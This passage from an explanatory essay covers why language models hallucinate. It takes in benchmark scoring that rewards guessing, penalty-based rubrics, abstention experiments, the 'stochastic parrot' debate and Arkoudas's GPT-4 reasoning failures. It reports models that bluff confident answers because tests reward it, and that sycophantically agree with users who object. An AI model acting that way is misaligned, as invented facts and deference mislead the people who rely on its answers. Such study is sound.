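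Modern models have a similar difficulty with spelling, because they process text as tokens rather than letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, and other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

Models also fail to use facts they have. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Over 2,925 such questions, eight combinations of model and reasoning setting chose the wrong scientist 2.5% to 37.2% of the time. In many of these cases, the model had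 correctly answered a separate question about the decisive fact.

A second set of 500 questions concerned everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. (The right choice is to drive, since the car needs to be there.) Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6% of these, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek in 36.4%. The researchers designed the questions as traps, so these aren't everyday error rates. They attribute the errors to frequent associations in the training text, such as the one between short distances and walking. Their mathematical model assumes that the details of the question don't shift the balance between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The observation that a model can have the relevant facts in its weights and still answer wrongly doesn't depend on this assumption, and it limits what the singleton rate can explain.

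### Is hallucination inevitable?

Two theoretical results have encouraged the view that hallucination can never be eliminated. One comes from the earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, which introduced the singleton argument for calibrated models. Its analysis includes neither questions nor the option of saying "I don't know". The 2025 paper added both.

The other result concerns computability. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a "ground truth", which can be any function a computer program could calculate. It proves that no computable model can match every such function, so a model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate on some problems.

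*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the proof. It lists all the models and all the possible inputs in order. It then defines the correct answers so that they differ from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. If the construction returns to each model infinitely many times, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. More training doesn't help, because the list can include every stage of every model's training.

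The proof defines this truth only to contradict the models, and it needn't resemble any facts about the world. The proof also treats a refusal as a mistake. Mohsin and colleagues' version uses two outputs, a default and an alternative. The alternative is correct if the model gives the default, and the default is correct in every other case. If the model outputs "I don't know", the correct output is therefore the default, and the model counts as hallucinating although it has stated nothing false.

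They add a more natural example, the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model that has to answer yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases, but a model that can also decline could avoid these errors by answering only when it has a proof. Mohsin and colleagues accept that a model can refuse here, but object that refusing shows the model to be incomplete. That is true, but declining to answer doesn't mislead anyone about whether a program stops.

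A model can make infinitely many errors and still err extremely rarely. If it failed only on questions longer than a million words, it would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would encounter those errors. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, in which all models fail in the same worst case, but still argues that hallucinations can be made negligibly rare. The paper assigns each input a set of acceptable outputs. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, a model that said nothing else would never hallucinate, so the worst case has to be one where refusing is often unacceptable.

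A model can also avoid the singleton bound by abstaining. Suppose the model in the birthday example says "I don't know" about everyone it has never seen, who come up in 20% of questions, while the training text always gives a date. In that 20% of cases, the model confidently produces an output that the training text would not, so δ is 20%. Subtracting δ reduces the minimum error rate to zero. The theorem still holds, but the model is no longer calibrated in the sense that pretraining encourages.

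Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates as long as the database is correct, but few people would want it as an assistant. They also cite proofs by other theorists that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. A model can therefore avoid hallucination completely, but only by giving up some answers that would have been right.

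### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training can make a model less calibrated than it was after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that reduce hallucination, but they think guessing persists because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero, while "I don't know" always scores zero. For example, a guess at Ilse Brandvoort's birthday with a 0.3% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.003 points.

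When a test gives no credit for admitting ignorance, a model that does so will rank below an otherwise identical one that guesses. Exams give students the same incentive, but students also learn outside school that making things up can be embarrassing, whereas language models, according to Kalai and colleagues, are always taking an exam.

To see how common this marking is, they examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model marks replies to real users' requests out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual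 errors scores 5 or 6, so an honest refusal may still score lower than a partly invented answer.

Some benchmarks can also give credit for bluffs because they use a language model to grade answers. The grader sometimes marks wrong answers as correct, particularly long ones, even in mathematics.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed a small sample of ten benchmarks, chosen for their influence. They also mention a test of social bias, on HELM's separate safety leaderboard, where "I don't know" is often the correct answer. The survey is good evidence that the most prominent tests of 2025 rewarded guessing, but it doesn't measure how much those tests affected training. The researchers say that developers effectively optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, methods and models. This is plausible for companies that advertise such scores, but it is the least documented step in the argument.

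### Penalties and confidence thresholds

A test can discourage guessing by taking away points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and cancelling pt on both sides leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence is greater than t.

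A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 0.5/0.5, or 1 point. For 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the preprint gives 2, a misprint), and for 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
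| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Someone who is 80% sure should answer under the first three rules and abstain under the last. AA-Omniscience's index uses the second rule. A test can create the same incentive without penalties by giving t points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI researchers apply such penalties. The first is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Stating the rule lets a good model guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do, instead of having to guess how cautious to be.

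The second change is to use open rubrics in the mainstream benchmarks. A separate hallucination test has little influence if a dozen better-known tests reward guessing.

### What abstention costs

The *Nature* version tests these ideas on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With ordinary instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% unanswered, and o4-mini left 2.6%.

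The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of questions unanswered. Its right answers rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. By abstaining earlier, GPT-5-mini had given up about 6 right answers per hundred questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones.

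Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to make four larger models abstain. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and withheld them if they disagreed. The table shows the results without and with this check, as percentages of all questions. The wrong and unanswered shares are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may shift them by a point or two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
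|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every right answer it withheld. Users may well like that, but the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who wants to lead an accuracy ranking would not adopt it. It also takes three calls to the model for each question. In most of the wrong answers that remain, the model made the same mistake twice, which comparing its own answers can't detect.

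When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check raised every model's score, whatever the penalty. With no penalty, the researchers used a different version of the check, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. Stating the rule also helped on its own. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty increased, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

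This experiment shows which methods a different scoring rule would favour, and that models respond to a stated penalty. Because the models were already trained, it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a model with such penalties from the start. That question still matters even though models have improved, because Claude Fable 5.2 still guesses often on AA-Omniscience.

### Preference training

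Like benchmarks, human raters influence post-training. Developers train models on raters' judgements of which reply is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters prefer a definite birthday to "I don't know" and don't check the date, this training makes invented dates more likely.

Raters also tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, review this research and cite a study by Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user, in five AI assistants. Müller and colleagues conclude that when a model changes its answer after a user objects, it may only be deferring to the user. For example, if someone tells a model that Brandvoort was surely born in March, the model might agree and supply a day, and the second answer would have no more support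 than the first.

This is a particular problem for people who want criticism. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns researchers that when they ask a model for feedback on their interpretation, it tends to agree, which reinforces what they already believed.

Human feedback can also reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues credit it with making models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognise a well-known myth but can rarely tell that an obscure date is wrong, so it makes sense that this training works better on myths.

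### Incentives or architecture?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, December 2025) rejects the explanation based on scoring and argues that hallucination follows from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In its view, a transformer records only which tokens tend to occur together, so it has no access to the world the words describe. Where its training text is sparse, it fills the gap with a plausible continuation. A low probability means only that the text contains few precedents, not that the model knows it lacks the answer. On this account, rewards can change how often a model writes "I don't know", but they can't give it a basis for deciding when to write it.

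Part of this is clearly right, since no penalty can teach a model Brandvoort's birthday. But Kalai and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The first half of their paper traces hallucination to missing information, without mentioning incentives. They use their argument about scoring to explain why models don't admit that the information is missing.

A transformer can withhold an answer by producing "I don't know" as its continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov also say that it can't, because it has to produce some continuation, but they acknowledge that abstention is a learned pattern of words. The SimpleQA results suggest that models partly succeed in abstaining on the right questions. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When the researchers made it guess, the additional answers were right only about 9% of the time. If it had abstained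 at random, the two figures would have been about the same. Something in the model therefore distinguishes questions it is likely to get right from the others, whether or not this counts as knowing what it doesn't know.

The rebuttal's experimental evidence comes from an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). They trained Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, on questions about American rivers, replacing the answers it had got wrong with "I don't know". When the trained model abstained, it was right to do so 56.7% of the time, which they call barely better than chance. It abstained in 63.7% of the cases where it should have.

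Chance is 50% only if abstaining is the right response to half of the questions, so the comparison is hard to interpret. The training also seems to have gone badly in general, since the model's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.6%, and fell just as far in a second version trained only to recall facts. More importantly, the model learned to abstain by imitating examples. No reward or penalty depended on whether its answers were right, so the experiment didn't test the proposal that the rebuttal disputes. The experiment also covers only one small model and a single run.

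Their own solution is a "Licensing Oracle", a program that checks each claim against a database and blocks any it can't confirm. With the oracle, the system gave no false answers to questions the database couldn't support, and it answered 89.1% of the river questions correctly. Retrieval without the oracle reached 89.5% but couldn't abstain. A second test, with 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another, gave almost the same results.

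This is less surprising than it sounds, because the questions came from the same data as the database, so the oracle was in effect comparing the model's answers with the answer key. Ackermann and Emanuilov also assumed that the software would extract every claim from the text perfectly. A language model had filled in about 15% of the database's attributes, and some of those may be wrong. The oracle had to refuse any question that no database covers.

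Such a check can still be useful where good databases exist, such as for drug doses or company accounts. But it doesn't show which side is right about the cause of hallucination, because Kalai and colleagues' own example of a model that never hallucinates also relies on a database and refuses to answer anything outside it. To settle the dispute, someone would have to do what neither group has done and train copies of the same capable model with different penalties for wrong answers. They would then need to check whether the copies with higher penalties withhold mainly their wrong answers or their right ones too.

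## The stochastic parrot description and the argument behind it

Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer has no access to the world its words describe is older than ChatGPT. Linguists were already debating it when Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They use the term for a system that stitches text together "haphazardly" and "without any reference to meaning".

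Most of their paper is about other things: the energy and money that large models consume, the prejudices models pick up from web text, and datasets too big for anyone to document. Google, which employed two of the authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, asked that the paper be retracted or its employees' names be removed, according to the encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot*. Google then reportedly fired both, as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025) recall in *Unsafe AI for Education*, an interview with Emily Bender about the phrase.

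### No intent behind the text

The passage on parrots begins with how people understand one another. A speaker chooses words with the listener in mind, and the listener uses what they both know to work out what the speaker wants to convey. Readers do the same with a stranger's text, forming a rough picture of who wrote it and why, and interpreting the words accordingly.

Bender and her co-authors argue that a language model's text does not rest on an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of what the reader is thinking. They conclude that the text's coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", because readers look for a meaning and so find one.

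In the paper's example, two researchers who study extremism asked GPT-3 about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. It produced a biography of the group's leader, with a year of birth, military commands in Chechnya and Abkhazia, and a seat in parliament since 2016. The biography reads as if someone had looked up these details. The sentence "Her birthday is 12 March" has the same effect. A person who wrote that about Ilse Brandvoort would normally have got the date from somewhere, so a reader may assume that the sentence has a basis when it has none.

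Bender and her co-authors say that generated text can't rest on an intent because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This step is easy to attack because much of the web consists of people doing exactly that, as Salvaggio (2026) points out in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage. Salvaggio answers that web text preserves the form of such exchanges but not the intent, so training on it doesn't give a model intent.

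This defence also depends on the claim that a learner can't infer the intent from the text. The 2021 paper takes that claim mainly from earlier work.

### The argument from form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) set out the full argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding). By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke:

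M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents, so M is a collection of pairs (e, i). Understanding an expression e means getting from e to the right i. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a real window in a room that the speaker and listener share.

Bender and Koller distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use an expression. A photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera" wants a pose with one hand inside the coat. The listener can't find that in a dictionary and has to infer it from the situation and from what people know about portraits of Napoleon.

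Put as a list, the argument is short:

1. Developers train language models on form alone.
2. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
3. No learner can acquire that relation from form alone.
4. Language models therefore don't learn meaning, and so don't understand.

The argument does not depend on the size of the model or the amount of training text. If its premises hold, its conclusion applies equally to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and to a network a thousand times larger.

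Bender and Koller also cite research on children to support their argument. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and infants in an English-speaking setting learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a few sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. This support is weaker than it looks, because children watching television can see things as well as hear speech, but have nobody to interact with. Models also learn fluent German from text alone, which suggests that children's failure to learn from a source is a poor guide to whether a model can.

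### The octopus

The best-known part of the paper is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through a cable on the sea floor. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

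O manages small talk well, because small talk mostly has a social purpose and any reply in the right style will do. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. O has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with any object and couldn't build the catapult. But B used to say "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends the same reply, and A may well accept it.

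Finally a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what A is talking about. A would discover the deception at this point, but the bear eats A first.

Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus learned how words go together without learning what they are about, and that it passed for B only because A interpreted its replies. They also typed a plea about a bear and some sticks into GPT-2, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

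Bender and Koller also give two shorter, less dramatic examples. In the first, a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a large public store of code, without ever seeing what any program does, and is then asked to run one. In the second, a model is trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are absurdly unfair, but chose them because they show so plainly what the training data lacks.

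### Do models still learn from form alone?

In 2020 the first premise described most language models accurately. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the phrase "stochastic parrot" was coined for models that had only learned to predict text, and that today's models are nothing like those. Post-training adds feedback from human judgements and automatic scoring, and many models also train on images.

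Bender and Koller anticipated much of this objection. They restrict their argument to systems trained only to predict text, and they accept that a learner could acquire some meaning from richer data, such as photographs paired with text or conversations with a record of whether they succeeded. A human rater's preference is roughly that kind of record. They make a similar concession about Java. Public code often includes unit tests, which specify a program's expected output for a given input, and a learner able to interpret them would have some access to what the code does. Developers now score models on whether the programs they write pass such tests.

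Bender has largely kept her position since. In October 2024 she told Costello and colleagues that what goes on in large language models is "form only", and that their training data is "literally sequences of letters". On images, she said that people will believe a model contains more of a link between text and picture than it really does, because they do so much of the interpretation themselves. She may well be right about people, but she allows that there is some link, and if there is, the first premise no longer holds as stated. The remaining disagreement is about how much meaning the extra training conveys.

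Raters probably convey little about obscure facts, which they seldom know, but they convey a great deal about tone, helpfulness and what a question is asking for. Salvaggio defends most of the 2021 passage. The part he finds hardest to accept is its claim that the text does not rest on any model of the reader, since a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

### Does meaning have to lie outside language?

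Some philosophers reject the second premise. One tradition, usually traced to Ludwig Wittgenstein, holds that the meaning of a word is its use. Another, inferential role semantics, holds that a word's meaning is its role in inferences. On this view, someone who concludes from "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" that Kampala is a city, that it lies in Uganda and that Nairobi is not Uganda's capital has grasped most of the meaning of "capital". Text records an enormous amount of both use and inference, so if either theory is right, a model could learn meaning from form.

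Bender and Koller reply that "meaning is use" refers to people using language in the world to convey something to other people, not to which words occur near each other in a text. This is a fair reading of Wittgenstein, whose famous early example is a builder calling to an assistant for slabs. The reply is less effective against the inferential theory, on which meaning depends mainly on the connections among sentences, though some defenders of that theory think inference is itself a social practice in which people give reasons and answer for them.

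The objection is more convincing for some words than for others. With "eight" or "prime number", it is hard to say what a person who drew every correct inference would still be missing. Bender and Koller themselves allow that intents can concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. The objection is less convincing for "coconut", because a person who had memorised every sentence about coconuts but couldn't find one in a fruit bowl would lack something that most speakers have.

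The argument is harder to apply to the names of dead people, which matters because so many invented facts concern people. A student who has only read about Claude Shannon can still say something true about him. On Saul Kripke's account of names, this works because the student's use of the name continues a chain that leads back to people who knew Shannon. A model's output continues the same chain, at least mechanically. Bender and Koller could answer that the student intends to refer to the same person as earlier writers did, while the model intends nothing. That answer relies on intent rather than contact with the world, since neither the student nor the model ever met Shannon.

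### "Three plus five equals"

The third premise, that form can't teach meaning, led to a prediction that now looks wrong. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and let it continue. It got the sum wrong, and they judged that no pure language model could solve the problem. Current models complete it easily, and the strongest ones do research mathematics.

Two defences of the example fail. The first is that today's models have had post-training, so they aren't pure language models. But if post-training makes the difference, it teaches something that, according to the premise, form can't teach, and the argument no longer covers the models people use. The second is that a model could have memorised "three plus five equals eight", which must occur many times in the training text. But if memory is enough, the sum was never a test of meaning, and GPT-2's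 failure didn't show anything either.

A third reply is to accept the success but deny that it shows understanding. Bender and Koller do this when they discuss programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without paired examples. If these programs ever match ordinary translation programs, they write, a perhaps surprising consequence would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This position is consistent, but someone who dismisses every success this way can't also use failures as evidence, as the paper does with its examples of the bear and the sum.

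The paper also argues that the octopus must eventually fail because people constantly have new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system that doesn't grasp meaning can only memorise. But a network that had learned a procedure for addition wouldn't need to memorise every sum, just as a child who can add doesn't. Even in the story, O generalises by treating words that appear in similar contexts as roughly interchangeable. Researchers can look inside a network for such procedures, so experiments can partly test the assumption.

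A narrow version of the premise holds, since no amount of text can show anyone what a coconut looks like, even if it describes one in detail. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning. Whether a sufficiently detailed reflection would count as meaning depends on how meaning is defined, and their definition rules it out.

### What Bender and Mitchell now say about the phrase

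Bender recalls that she and her co-authors felt "on thin ice" when they wrote the parrot passage in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), because in late 2020 hardly anyone used language models to write text for people to read. The models were mostly parts of other systems. In automatic transcription, for example, one component proposed several word sequences that fitted the sound, and a language model picked the most likely one. The information came from the speaker, which was no longer the case once people began to ask chatbots for facts.

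Bender's main clarification is that the phrase is "just a description". She would now stress the verb, because "to parrot" means to repeat without understanding, whereas actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. The phrase is not an argument and makes no prediction that an experiment could refute. Its accuracy depends on the reasoning in the 2020 paper. Calling a model a stochastic parrot therefore doesn't explain why it invented a birthday.

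When Costello suggested that models produce new text rather than repeating old text, Bender answered that "stochastic" already covers this. The word means random according to a probability distribution, so the system parrots its training text, but not verbatim. Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", gives a similar explanation in a 2026 post, writing that models chain together short spans that are likely to follow one another rather than playing back whole passages.

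Original wording can therefore never count against the description. But if the spans are short enough, people also build new sentences out of old pieces. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made roughly this point when he tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot and so was everyone else. Bender considers it dehumanising to say this of people. She replies that a person who hears a familiar language always perceives the form together with guesses about what the speaker meant, while a model has only the form. The description therefore depends on the words "without any reference to meaning", and the claim about stitching adds little.

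Bender and Mitchell also limit what the label applies to. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. In the slides of her February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she calls it a marketing term and complains that biologists' useful programs for predicting protein structure share a name with text generators. Mitchell's post distinguishes a language model from the larger system around it and says that AI systems as a whole are not stochastic parrots. An assistant that searches the web and runs code is such a system. In *on flocks*, Salvaggio prefers the term "stochastic flocks" to the parrot description for software agents.

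The distinction between model and system matters when a user needs a correct answer. Salvaggio imagines an assistant that checks a live timetable to confirm whether a train has left. He thinks this changes little at the level of meaning, since the state of the train reaches the model as more text. He may be right, but it matters a great deal to the passenger that the answer now rests on evidence. Linguists usually use "grounding" to mean a connection between words and things, but a claim can also be grounded in the sense that identifiable evidence supports it. A system could have this second kind of grounding without the first if it reported the timetable correctly but didn't understand what a train is. Understanding doesn't guarantee evidence either, since a stationmaster who understands trains could still guess.

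Bender sometimes conflates the two. In a lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is wrong, since the best models answer most of the hard questions in AA-Omniscience correctly from memory. Her point is stronger if she means that the same process produces both true and false sentences, as the philosophers who favour the word "bullshit" also argue. But that process can still produce far more of one than the other.

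### Seven claims under one label

Other people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" more loosely than its authors do. Critics have identified at least seven different claims that people use it to make, only some of which evidence could settle.

| What "stochastic parrot" may mean | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| The model is a table of which words tend to follow which | Yes, and it is false |
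| Its skill is a surface pattern that collapses on unfamiliar problems | Yes |
| It can't revise its beliefs after training | Yes, once "revise" has a definition |
| It has no goals | In part |
| It has no consciousness or inner life | Not by any agreed test |
| It can't answer for what it states | No, this concerns its standing among people |
| It doesn't reason | Only for a specified kind of reasoning |

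A word table describes the old trigram models but not a transformer, which builds internal representations of long passages and can continue sentences that nobody has written before. Bender and her co-authors knew this, and their paper contrasts the short context of older models with the transformer's ability to stay on topic for paragraphs. Refuting the word table therefore refutes a popular version of the phrase, not theirs.

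In 2020 there was good evidence that the models' skill was superficial. Bender and Koller cite a study of BERT, a Google model that had done surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. When researchers added examples that negated part of the originals, its score dropped to chance. It did markedly worse than chance on another test, designed so that shortcuts based on overlapping words would fail. Models have since become much harder to fool in this way, but the trick questions from Hu and colleagues showed that it is still possible.

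A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so in one sense it can't revise anything. But within a conversation it can use a correction or a retrieved page, and GPT-3 could already pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Whether this counts as real revision depends on what "real" means.

Goals raise a similar problem. We can observe a model working as an agent pursue a task over many steps and change its plan when one fails, but more observation won't settle whether the goals are its own. Inner life is even harder to test, yet Bender includes its absence in the description. She told Costello and colleagues that people who hear "stochastic parrot" as an insult take it to mean that a model has no inner life, "which is true", and that this is what she and her coauthors mean by it. She offered no separate argument for this claim, and the octopus thought experiment can't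 supply one, because its octopus, O, gets lonely and so has an inner life.

Accountability matters more in the 2021 paper than most quotations from it suggest. Bender and her co-authors worry about text that enters a conversation without anyone being responsible for its truth. In a footnote, they deny that steering a model towards a topic or style amounts to communicative intent. To distinguish the two, they ask whether the system, "or the organization deploying the system", is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By this test, whether a model is a parrot depends partly on whether the company deploying it is accountable, which a court or legislature could change without altering the model's weights.

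The "stochastic parrot" label causes the most confusion when it is applied to reasoning. Someone who uses it may mean that models fail at certain problems, which is testable, or that they succeed without the right internal process, which is testable only if that process is specified. A person can also reject the label and still think that models reason badly, as the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas did in 2023.

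## Arkoudas's case: not a parrot, but a poor reasoner

Arkoudas (2023), in *ChatGPT is no Stochastic Parrot*, rejects the "stochastic parrot" label for large language models but argues that they reason much worse than most people think. The article, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in August 2023, revises a commentary he wrote that January, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, he tested it for a second paper, *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), which sets out his case about reasoning at length.

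### Why he rejects the label

For the January commentary, Arkoudas informally tested ChatGPT on language, everyday physics, other people's states of mind, spatial relations, logic and mathematics. He writes in the introduction to the second paper that such systems build "genuine abstractions" and can be creative, but are severely limited at reasoning. In the abstract of the journal article, he writes that the technology has matured enough that the label "stochastic parrots" is "no longer warranted".

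Saying that a model is "no longer" a stochastic parrot assumes that the label depends on what the model can do, which may change as models improve. But Bender and Koller's argument applies to any model trained only on text, however large or skilful. Arkoudas's reply is therefore most effective against the popular use of the phrase, which means that a model only recombines scraps of its training text. A model that has learned what makes a poem a limerick, and can write one about a bridge inspection, does more than recombine text.

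Arkoudas largely agrees with Bender about intent. In a footnote to the second paper, he writes that language models have no desires, beliefs or other mental states, which he thinks only brains, or systems with the same causal powers, can produce. So one can believe that a model has no intent behind its words and still find "parrot" a poor description of how it produces them.

### What he means by reasoning

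Arkoudas defines reasoning as making arguments and, more importantly, justifying them. An argument's premises entail its conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. For example, "Everyone on the project can swim" and "Ilse Brandvoort can't swim" together entail that Brandvoort isn't on the project.

Much everyday reasoning is looser. Someone who sees a plumber's van in the neighbours' drive may conclude that the neighbours are having plumbing work done, but the plumber could be a friend visiting. Arkoudas tests only deduction, where the standard of correctness is clear. He uses the term broadly to include calculation and finding a situation that meets a list of conditions.

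Each step in a proof must follow by a rule that never leads from true statements to a false one, so a correct final answer is not enough. For Arkoudas, reasoning means "deriving the right answer for the right reasons", and the only way to test it is to ask for an explanation and read it.

This is why he distrusts benchmarks. Most of the reasoning tests of the time were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and a model can often pick the right option from a superficial cue, such as the word "not". The questions may also have been in its training data. OpenAI checked for such overlaps by searching the training text for three random 50-character snippets from each test problem, but this method misses reworded problems. Arkoudas instead invented or adapted 21 problems, questioned GPT-4 about its answers, and analysed the replies by hand. GPT-4 solved none of them. The table gives five of the simpler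 failures.

| Problem | GPT-4's first answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mable had a pulse at 9 a.m. and a blood pressure reading at 7 p.m., and died at 11 p.m. Was she alive at noon? | Impossible to say | Yes |
| How many negation signs are there in a row of 27? | 28 | 27 |
| How many subsets of a list of eleven even numbers add up to 37? | 4 | None |
| Facing south in South Dakota, is Boston to the left or the right? | Right | Left |
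| Colour six linked points red or green so that no two linked points match | A colouring | Impossible for these links |

### Three worked examples

To rule out a memorised answer, Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to choose two random numbers between 1381 and 1453 and multiply them. It chose 1405 and 1421 and gave the product as 1,996,025. The right answer is 1405 × 1400 + 1405 × 21 = 1,967,000 + 29,505 = 1,996,505. GPT-4's number has the right length, and its first four digits and last digit are correct. Like the titles that chatbots invented for Kalai's dissertation, it has the form of a correct answer. GPT-4 showed no working, so a reader would have to redo the multiplication to notice the error.

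In another test, Arkoudas greeted GPT-4 five times, with "Hi", "Hello", "Greetings", "Hi there" and "Hullo!". He then told it that three of the greetings had come from his girlfriend and asked how many had come from him. GPT-4 answered four instead of two. It assumed there had been seven greetings and listed the five real ones as if they made seven. The subtraction, 7 − 3 = 4, is correct, but Arkoudas calls the count of seven "hallucinated". It is also a hallucination in the strict sense, since nothing in the conversation supported it.

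The last example concerns modus tollens, the rule behind the conclusion about Brandvoort and the project. If every P is a Q, and a is not a Q, then a is not a P. Arkoudas asked GPT-4 for a case that breaks the rule, in which P(x) implies Q(x), Q(a) is false and P(a) is true. No such case exists, because if P(a) is true, the first condition makes Q(a) true as well. GPT-4 offered several:

1. It let P mean "is even", Q mean "is positive" and a be −2. It noted that even numbers are not always positive, which breaks the first condition, but wrote that this did not rule out a solution. It then concluded that all three conditions held.
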